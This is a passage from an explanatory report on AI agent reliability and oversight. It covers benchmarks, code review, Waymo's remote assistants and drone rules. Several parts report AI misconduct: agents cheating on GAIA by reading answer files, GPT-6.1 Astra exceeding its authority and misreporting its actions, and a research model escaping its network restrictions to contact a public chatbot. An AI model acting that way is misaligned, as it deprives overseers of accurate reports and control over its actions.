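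Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why they could not simply apply this definition to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list all the web pages and requests an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. A learning system may do a job without a written rule, but whoever certifies it still needs to define failure, so the difficulty of writing exact rules remains at the testing stage.

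### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The questions are easy for most people but may require several web searches, a spreadsheet and a calculation. Each model also handled simulated airline customers in another test, τ-bench. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

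Every model tried each task five times. The team then had a language model rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might write them, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults such as timeouts into about one in five calls to outside software, and changed the format of dates and field names. If a model had a setting for deliberate randomness, they turned it to zero so that any variation in its results had another source.

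The team publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The figures are averages over both sets of tasks.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
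| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5 completed more than four times as many tasks as Haiku and was slightly less consistent. Much of Haiku's consistency came from failing so often. GPT-5.5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task within each set, its expected score over five runs would have been about 0.35, half of what it achieved. It evidently succeeds almost every time on many tasks, fails almost every time on others, and is unpredictable on the rest. A manager can learn from experience which tasks in the first two groups to delegate, but the third group is harder to manage.

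Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and compliance with rules had clearly improved, while consistency and discrimination had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They coped better with broken tools than with reworded requests, although a person would usually find rewording easier to handle.

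Newer models are better than older ones at recognising their failures when dealing with airline customers, but not on GAIA, where some are worse. The most accurate of the 15 models completed 80 per cent of tasks, but its score for recognising its failures (discrimination) was 0.54, barely better than chance. A firm could not safely use that model's confidence to decide which cases a person should review.

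Some of the progress in calibration may be a by-product of accuracy. An agent that always reported 90 per cent confidence would score about 0.27 for calibration if it completed 17 per cent of its tasks and 0.81 if it completed 71 per cent, although its reported confidence had not changed. The improvement probably goes beyond this, since one recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, now underestimates its accuracy on GAIA. In tasks with airline customers, though, the researchers still found severe overconfidence in every model, which only the newer Claude models had modestly reduced. The caveat about accuracy also matters for overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, because nearly all of its rise from 0.69 to 0.84 came from predictability.

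The fall in rule violations is more encouraging. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* entry shows that this older model broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of its airline conversations, for example by changing a booking without permission or failing to check the customer's identity. Recent models do so far less often. Their most common violation is a wrong charge or refund, which a firm can usually correct. But each model was tested in only 130 conversations, made up of 26 tasks run five times each. If an agent did something disastrous in one conversation out of 100, there would be a more than one in four chance of this never happening during the test. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

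In Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5, consistency is 0.84 on tasks with airline customers and 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers suggest this may be because the airline agent has a fixed set of tools and a written policy, whereas an agent on GAIA can go anywhere on the web, so a small misunderstanding may send it on an entirely different search. If so, offices can make agents more dependable by restricting where they work, as Kiva did with its robots.

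### How far to trust the scores

The team has since corrected its formula for consistency, which originally gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, even if four succeeded. When the researchers announced the preprint in *New Paper*, they reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 per cent. In the final results the range is 55 to 87 per cent, although these also include newer models and other corrections.

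One of those repairs concerned cheating on GAIA, where some agents could find the answers without doing the work. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, folder names revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. Princeton describes many cases in which an agent went straight to such a copy. The team has since closed these routes. An office may face a similar problem if it rewards an agent for a measurable result and doesn't check how the agent achieved it.

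The study's two tests cover only a small part of office work, and the team ran each model with just one set of supporting software per test. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest models in the study date from May 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model.

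One objection is that reliability is redundant. If models keep improving, they will eventually succeed every time, and an agent that always succeeds is consistent and has no failures to predict. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder tests. Until models are perfect, it matters whether a model keeps failing on the same tasks, which a firm can identify and stop assigning to it, or fails on different ones each time.

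The objection is stronger for some parts of reliability than for others. At 99 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency cannot be lower than about 0.96, however the failures are distributed, so the distinction between accuracy and consistency fades as models improve. Accuracy does not limit harm in the same way, because the failures in the remaining 1 per cent of tasks could all be files saved in the wrong folder or all be deleted databases. A high accuracy score also applies only to conditions like those in the test.

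The researchers argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on what happens to its output. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its suggestions before they take effect, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. This can't hold for all work, since a firm may reasonably leave even frequent mistakes unchecked when they do little harm.

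A firm may have to pay when nobody checks what its chatbot tells customers, as a case against Air Canada shows. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the advice elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. The decision made the airline responsible for what its chatbot told people. This gives firms a financial reason to check a chatbot's advice, though the tribunal did not require a person to supervise it.

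### Longer tasks and higher standards

Success also depends on the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve that relates a model's success to the time each task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents often finish tasks several times faster than people.

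In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's horizon at 80 per cent success was over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, and METR's exact figure was 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five.

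Few offices would leave important work unattended at 80 per cent. METR publishes no horizon for 99 per cent because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A simple calculation can illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, with time measured by how long a person would need. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of 16 hours, its chance of success on a task of t hours is

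0.5^(t/16)

AI agents have an estimated success rate of 80 per cent on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 14 minutes. An office that needed a 99 per cent success rate would have to divide two days of work into quarter-hour pieces and make sure each was correct before starting the next.

The calculation is only an illustration, and it may be too generous. It predicts 5 hours at 80 per cent, but METR's figure was about 3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, with task length on a logarithmic scale. A curve of that kind drawn through 16 hours at 50 per cent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent reaches 99 per cent at about 4 minutes instead of 14. This difference is due entirely to the shape of the curve. The 16-hour starting point is also doubtful, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

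Agents' failure rates also vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Shorter tasks or repeated attempts would mainly help with the last group. This pattern is similar to the one in GPT-5.5's consistency score and suggests that the type of task matters as well as its length.

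METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, so these minutes may soon become hours. A more lasting limitation may be that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions, and a program can check most of the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Much office work depends on conversations with colleagues and on unwritten standards. New employees also lack that background at first, so METR compares its task times with those of a new hire or contractor, not an experienced member of staff.

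### Help from people and the limits of review

A success rate can also hide the help an agent received. If an agent completes nine out of ten long tasks, but somebody had to intervene in six of the nine, most of its successes depended on somebody being available. Counting the interventions wouldn't show how much labour the agent saved, because an intervention might be a brief change of direction or a full rescue.

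*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human review in an ordinary business. The study followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

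The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The changes also became larger and included more new features and repairs, so developers had not simply divided their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as the work of AI.

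To estimate the effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had not changed. This accounts for early adopters already being more productive, but it can't fully account for developers choosing when to start and how much to use the tools, perhaps because they had suitable work at the time. He and colleagues are therefore more confident that AI raised output than they are about the exact amount. They also regard the company as a favourable case because it gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

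Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with and could not keep up. Within months, software was reviewing more of them than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company had to reverse or repair did not rise.

The constant rate of reversals may mean that the software reviewed code as well as people had, or that human reviews never caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal. Colleagues also use review to learn how a program works and to keep it easy to change, and neglecting either might not show for years. A constant rate on nearly twice the output also means nearly twice as many faulty changes for each developer. Still, the company's experience offers little support for the idea that people stay wherever a decision requires judgement. Reviewing code takes a good deal of judgement, and the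 company handed much of the reviewing to software once there was too much code for people to read. It could do so partly because a developer can usually undo a bad change.

Other organisations seem to be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined changes to AI projects at 224 organisations, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written them.

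The review rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but this does not prove that people trust AI code more than human code. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active developers may account for it. The study could identify AI code only when it left a trace, as it did in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end, so some of the code in the comparison group probably came from AI as well.

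At least one company has deliberately removed the human reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes StrongDM, a software company that tells its agents that people must not review the code. Reactions online were mixed. Some developers criticised the quality of the company's published code, and others argued that people should keep the final decision or at least review the most sensitive parts. These comments are weak evidence of how well the software works. The study by He and colleagues provides better evidence because they could count reversals, but the company they studied had reduced human review without banning it.

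Many firms give reviewers AI tools to help them. In a survey for *Level Up!*, developers said these tools made their reviews faster and better. They used AI to draft comments, understand a change and decide what to read first. But those who used AI for review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up with the volume, and developers worried about relying on it too much. The survey can't show whether the tools failed to help or whether the busiest teams were more likely to adopt them.

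### Staying within limits

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something its user never permitted. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had designed the model to handle complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authority without asking for further instructions. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

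The new model was better in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Persistence makes an agent more useful to someone who wants it to work unsupervised, but an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain described the balance as difficult to find. A test that counted only completed tasks could have scored the new model higher because of the persistence that made it unsafe to release.

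This also counts against the argument that more capable models will automatically be reliable, although it rests on OpenAI's description of its own tests. Independent tests of a released model provide similar evidence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack a software supplier without authorisation. The tests involved no real systems, and few office tasks resemble a test of hacking ability, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would exceed its instructions.

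Firms can formalise some of these limits. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system can't change anyone's salary. Harder cases arise when an agent has legitimate access but meets a situation that its instructions don't cover. Suppose a manager asks it to book a venue, and the only suitable one requires a non-refundable deposit. Nobody has approved or forbidden the payment, so the agent has to judge whether the manager would agree to it. It could ask, but if it asks about every such choice, it saves the manager little work.

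Supervising an AI agent takes longer when its reports are inaccurate. A manager can review a day's work in a few minutes by reading the agent's summary, but only if the summary is accurate. Otherwise she has to compare it with a record of everything the agent did, which may take longer than doing the work herself. A slightly less capable agent that reports its actions accurately could save her more time.

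Monitoring software can do part of this work, though its alerts may come too late. Mint reported that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Staff were watching and could intervene, but the model had made contact before the first alert.

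## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A company that runs driverless taxis has to decide in advance which uncertain situations the software may handle by itself and which it should pass to a person, because a collision can't be undone the way a bad change to a program can. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. By late 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and provided about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. When the right action is unclear, Waymo's software can send a question to a remote assistant, who works at a screen and may be on another continent.

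### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. If the software can't identify the closed lane, it may send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. She tells the software which lane is closed, and it works out how to drive past.

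When an answer is not enough, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one example, a lorry needed to pass a Waymo car on a narrow, blocked street. The software does not normally use private driveways, but an assistant guided the car into one to make room. The software compares each proposal with what the car's sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. If the software finds no safe way to proceed, the car stops, and Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away.

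In February 2026, Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo said its software also sends some requests as an extra precaution, even when it could proceed confidently. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right training, who usually answers within seconds. Most of the time, the software resolves the issue itself before the answer arrives. Assistants return to a pool after each request and do not watch particular cars.

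A remote assistant who takes seconds to answer is too slow to prevent a collision, because a car at 25 miles an hour travels about 56 metres in five seconds. The software therefore brakes and swerves without help, and the assistant is out of the loop for those decisions. The assistant is in the loop for the decision to cross a junction if the car waits there until they confirm that it may go.

### Advice and remote driving

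A remote driver would steer, brake and accelerate over a radio link, and even a short video delay could make her steer too late. A remote assistant supplies a fact or a route, and software in the car controls the movement. Waymo's median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo argues in its letter that this delay matters much less for advice than it would for driving.

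Companies differ in how much they let remote assistants drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, does not let its assistants drive, and requires a lorry to reach safety by itself if no assistant answers. Tesla lets its staff take control of a car only after everything else has failed, and only if the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

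If a stuck car cannot be driven remotely, someone at the scene may have to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes the distinction between advice and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that supplying the one input a car needs can be enough to make someone its driver. He suggests that when a Waymo car requests help, it may temporarily drop to "Level 2", a category in which a person has to supervise the software continuously. The label could matter for licensing and liability, but under either label the assistant may make the decision while the software only carries it out.

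*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can do this if the advice conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. But if it requests help because it can't interpret the scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

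### How much work is left

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The real ratio at a given moment is less certain, because some cars are charging or parked and the 70 include a team that handles collisions and emergencies. Waymo treats its official ratio as a trade secret.

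With seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock, Waymo used 11,760 hours of their time a week while providing more than 400,000 rides. Each ride therefore took less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver would have spent the whole ride driving, and more time getting to the passenger. Nearly all the driving labour has gone, although assistants still answer some of the questions that come up. People also still clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars.

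All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene, and he argues in his report that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. The staffing figure implies a rough limit for Waymo: if each answer takes 30 seconds, its assistants could have given at most three or four per ride on average, even if they were never idle. Help could still be quite frequent within that limit, so "rare" may be too strong a word for the requests, though they take little human time.

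A few assistants can serve many cars because most requests are unrelated. Suppose 2,000 cars are on the road, each needs one answer an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 17 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants will typically vary by about 4, the square root of 17. A company that allowed for three times this variation would need 29 assistants, or one for every 69 cars. With 4,000 cars, the average doubles to 33 busy assistants, but the typical variation rises only to about 6. The company would need 51 assistants, or one for every 78 cars. A larger fleet therefore needs fewer assistants per car on ordinary days.

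### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission, signals began failing at about noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual for remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to cross, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

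Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes, which the commission counts as stops needing outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96 per cent of all the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

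The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and one car could stop several times. The authority also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo.

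Drivers follow a simple rule at a dark traffic signal. They treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns to cross. Waymo had programmed this rule into its software, but the software also had to determine whether the rule applied. A signal can look dark because it has lost power or because something is blocking the camera's view. At some junctions that day, police officers were directing traffic, and drivers had to follow their instructions instead.

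Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days. A car that mistook a working red light for a dead one could drive into crossing traffic, while a check normally took seconds. The danger of errors therefore explains the human check better than the lack of a rule does. But checks were quick only while few cars requested them at once.

Suppose 800 cars reach dark traffic signals and send requests in the same minute, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven assistants could handle those requests if they arrived evenly over an hour. If all 70 of Waymo's assistants worked only on these requests, the first 70 cars would have an answer after 30 seconds and the last after six minutes. More than 500 cars would wait longer than two minutes. To answer every car within a minute, Waymo would need 400 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cars that had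 been answered would soon reach other dark signals and might ask again.

The real surge is harder to explain, because 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer could handle 8,400 requests in an hour, more than one for every dark signal Waymo reported crossing all day. The requests may have arrived in bursts, the answers may have taken much longer than usual, or far fewer than 70 assistants may have been available. The figure of 70 dates from two months later and covers every city, and assistants may answer only the types of request they have trained for. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so poor connections may have contributed. The surge began at about sunset, when unlit junctions become harder to see, though Waymo has not given this as a cause.

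### One answer for many cars

Waymo can now mark a district as having no power and send that information to all its cars. This reduces the number of requests, so Waymo does not need enough assistants to answer every car separately. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

Knowing that there is a power cut makes it easier to trust a camera's report that a traffic signal is dark. Suppose that normally one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the software also mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About half of its reports of dark signals will then be wrong, so it makes sense to ask a person. If nine signals in ten have lost power, only about one report in 90,000 will be wrong. A person who marks the affected district on a map therefore provides most of the information that hundreds of separate confirmations would have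 given. However, marking the district doesn't help a car recognise a police officer in the junction.

A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service if necessary. Waymo took cars out of service in San Francisco, but only after they had added to the congestion.

Waymo can gain from running more cars per assistant, while ambulance patients and other drivers suffer much of the harm from a delay. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that, after the power cut, Mary Cummings, the engineering professor who ranked tasks by uncertainty, argued that the authorities should regulate remote assistance. Markey's office found no federal standards for it. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised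 for the disruption but would not disclose its ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

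| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The comparison covers crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's figures come from crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can check the calculation. Its staff have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Some choices in the method favour Waymo. For example, it assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human figure to include them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

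The main criticism, from analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. They also pointed out that the most catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways (motorways), and neither the benchmark nor Waymo's own data include much driving in snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but says nobody knows how many miles they drive.

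There are too few miles to compare deaths alone. Each year, Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, one would expect only three or four deaths in 271 million miles, so one serious crash could change the result considerably.

The figures also cover the software and its human assistants together, so they don't show how many crashes there would be if the software had to settle every question alone. And they omit the main harm in San Francisco, because they cover only crashes and a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

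### When the software does not ask

In San Francisco, the cars sent too many requests, but it is more dangerous when the software misreads a situation and so does not request help. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's cameras. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* takes this account from a recall notice Waymo filed in November.

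A human driver would probably have remembered the instruction. The rule that an officer's signal stays in force until another replaces it isn't hard to write down, and Waymo has since changed its software. It is harder to foresee which rules the car will need. Waymo's cars keep encountering unexpected situations for which they have "no script" (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). A remote assistant can help only if the software recognises that it needs help, the ability that had improved least reliably in office agents.

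Californian police sometimes slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes in front of it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he found this confusing at first but understood that he should stay behind the police car. A Waymo car tried to pass a police car doing this, and three other Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The company reported 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision or injury.

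California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways across the country until they can handle closed lanes, although it could have put drivers back in the cars for those journeys. The designers of the Kiva warehouse had also kept difficult situations away from their robots, but unlike Waymo, they controlled the place where their robots worked.

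A city is harder to control. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped in the water, blocking traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that the company paused its service in the city and told customers it would resume when the roads and forecast improved.

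## Delivery drones and their supervisors

A delivery drone can get out of many uncertain situations by returning to base. If there is a trampoline at the drop-off point, for example, the drone can turn back, and only the delivery is lost. A driverless taxi in a flooded street, however, has to stop somewhere, often in someone's way. The option to turn back makes it easier to write rules that a drone's software can follow without help.

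In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, proposed rules for drones that fly out of sight of the person responsible for them. The proposal, called Part 108, covers parcel delivery, crop spraying and inspection, among other uses. It shows fairly clearly which decisions the FAA expects software to make and which it would leave to people.

### One delivery from order to return

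When a customer orders lunch by drone from a shop four miles away, people have already made many of the decisions the flight depends on. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), a company would need approval for the area it wants to serve. It would have to mark the boundaries and the places for loading, take-off and landing, identify hazards, make sure radio coverage is adequate, and write a procedure for losing contact with a drone.

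Software then plans the route. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the drone pilot training company Pilot Institute, describes the plan as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A traffic service compares these blocks with the plans of other drones. If two plans overlap, software changes one of them without anyone having to look at a map.

Before take-off, an employee packs the lunch, checks that the parcel contains nothing hazardous and loads it. Software can do most of the other checks. *The unseen hand*, Marchbank's article for an Australian aviation safety magazine, quotes Cameron Devries of Textron Systems, which makes a small drone called the Aerosonde. Devries says his company automates routine checklist items and then has the system verify its own checks.

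The drone detects the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast and gives way to those aircraft. A supervisor several miles away can't see either aircraft and would have to rely on the same signals. The drone's software also monitors whether it is staying within its planned blocks of airspace.

Wind and rain are harder to deal with. The manufacturer publishes limits for the aircraft, and software can compare them with the forecast and the drone's own measurements. A supervisor may still want to stop flights when a storm is approaching, even if every reading is within the limits. But Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher whom Marchbank interviewed, points out that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft has hit turbulence or hail. The supervisor can add more to the software's decision if she has a weather radar.

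Suppose the drone hovers at the customer's house and lowers the parcel on a line. The company can program the software to wait if it detects anything inside a marked circle, and to send the drone home if the circle is still blocked after two minutes. Or the software can send a picture to a supervisor, who may recognise a garden chair and approve a spot beside it. She is then in the loop for the drop, though she did not help steer the drone.

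If the radio link fails, the supervisor can't help, and the drone has to follow a procedure that people wrote beforehand, such as waiting for the link to return, flying home or landing. Hobbs says that no link can be completely reliable, so a company has to plan for flights on which the supervisor can't intervene.

An emergency landing may also leave the supervisor too little time to decide. Textron has automated the first steps after an engine failure, so the aircraft reduces its use of electricity and heads for base while the operator thinks. A small delivery drone with a failing motor may not reach base. People can choose emergency landing sites in advance, but if none is within reach, the choice between a roof, a road and a garden has to be made in a few seconds. This is probably the hardest judgement of the flight, and a supervisor with many other drones is unlikely to make it in time.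 The software therefore has to make it, even if nobody has found a good rule for it.

### Why rules cover most of the flight

Regulators have made the flight easier to reduce to rules by turning questions of judgement into numbers a computer can look up. The drones would stay at or below 400 feet. They could fly within 50 feet of a power line or bridge with the owner's permission, because crewed aircraft rarely go there. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that the FAA would use LandScan USA, a population map made by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to estimate how many people a falling drone might endanger. This means the software doesn't have to recognise a busy neighbourhood if the map already marks it as one.

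The map shows where people normally are, so it is less useful when they gather somewhere else. The FAA would forbid flights over large open-air gatherings, and its examples include "crowded parks", but the map wouldn't show that a park is unusually full because of a picnic. Somebody also has to decide when a park becomes crowded. A company could set a limit of, say, 200 people and have software count them from the camera image. The software would then have a rule to follow, but a person would have to interpret the FAA's standard to set that limit.

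The rule for avoiding other aircraft is also exact, but it leaves some of the difficulty to other pilots. Drones would have to give way to all crewed aircraft near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, they would have to give way only to aircraft that broadcast their position, and aircraft without a working transmitter would have to give way to the drone. Software can apply this rule easily because, outside the listed areas, it never has to spot an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, but the pilot of that aircraft would have to spot a small drone.

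Pilots' associations and labour groups objected, and the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to hear more on this point. DroneUp, a drone company, also opposes giving drones this priority. It wants the FAA to require every crewed aircraft to carry a device that broadcasts its position instead, which would keep the rule simple for software without asking pilots to look for drones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

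A safe default, an action the drone takes whenever it is uncertain, makes up for many of the remaining gaps in the rules. If an unnecessary return costs the company $10 and lowering a parcel onto someone would do $100,000 of harm, the drone should return whenever it estimates the chance of such an accident at more than one in 10,000. It has to detect that it is uncertain whether the shape on the lawn is a toddler or a garden ornament, but it doesn't have to work out which it is. Software sometimes fails to detect its own uncertainty, as Waymo's cars have shown.

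The default is safe only while the drone has enough power to carry it out. Suppose the drone can fly for 25 minutes, the customer is eight minutes away and the company wants five minutes in reserve. On arrival, the drone has 17 minutes left and needs 13 of them for the journey home and the reserve. The supervisor's answer is therefore useful only if it comes within four minutes, or sooner if hovering drains the battery faster than cruising.

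### When the default does not start

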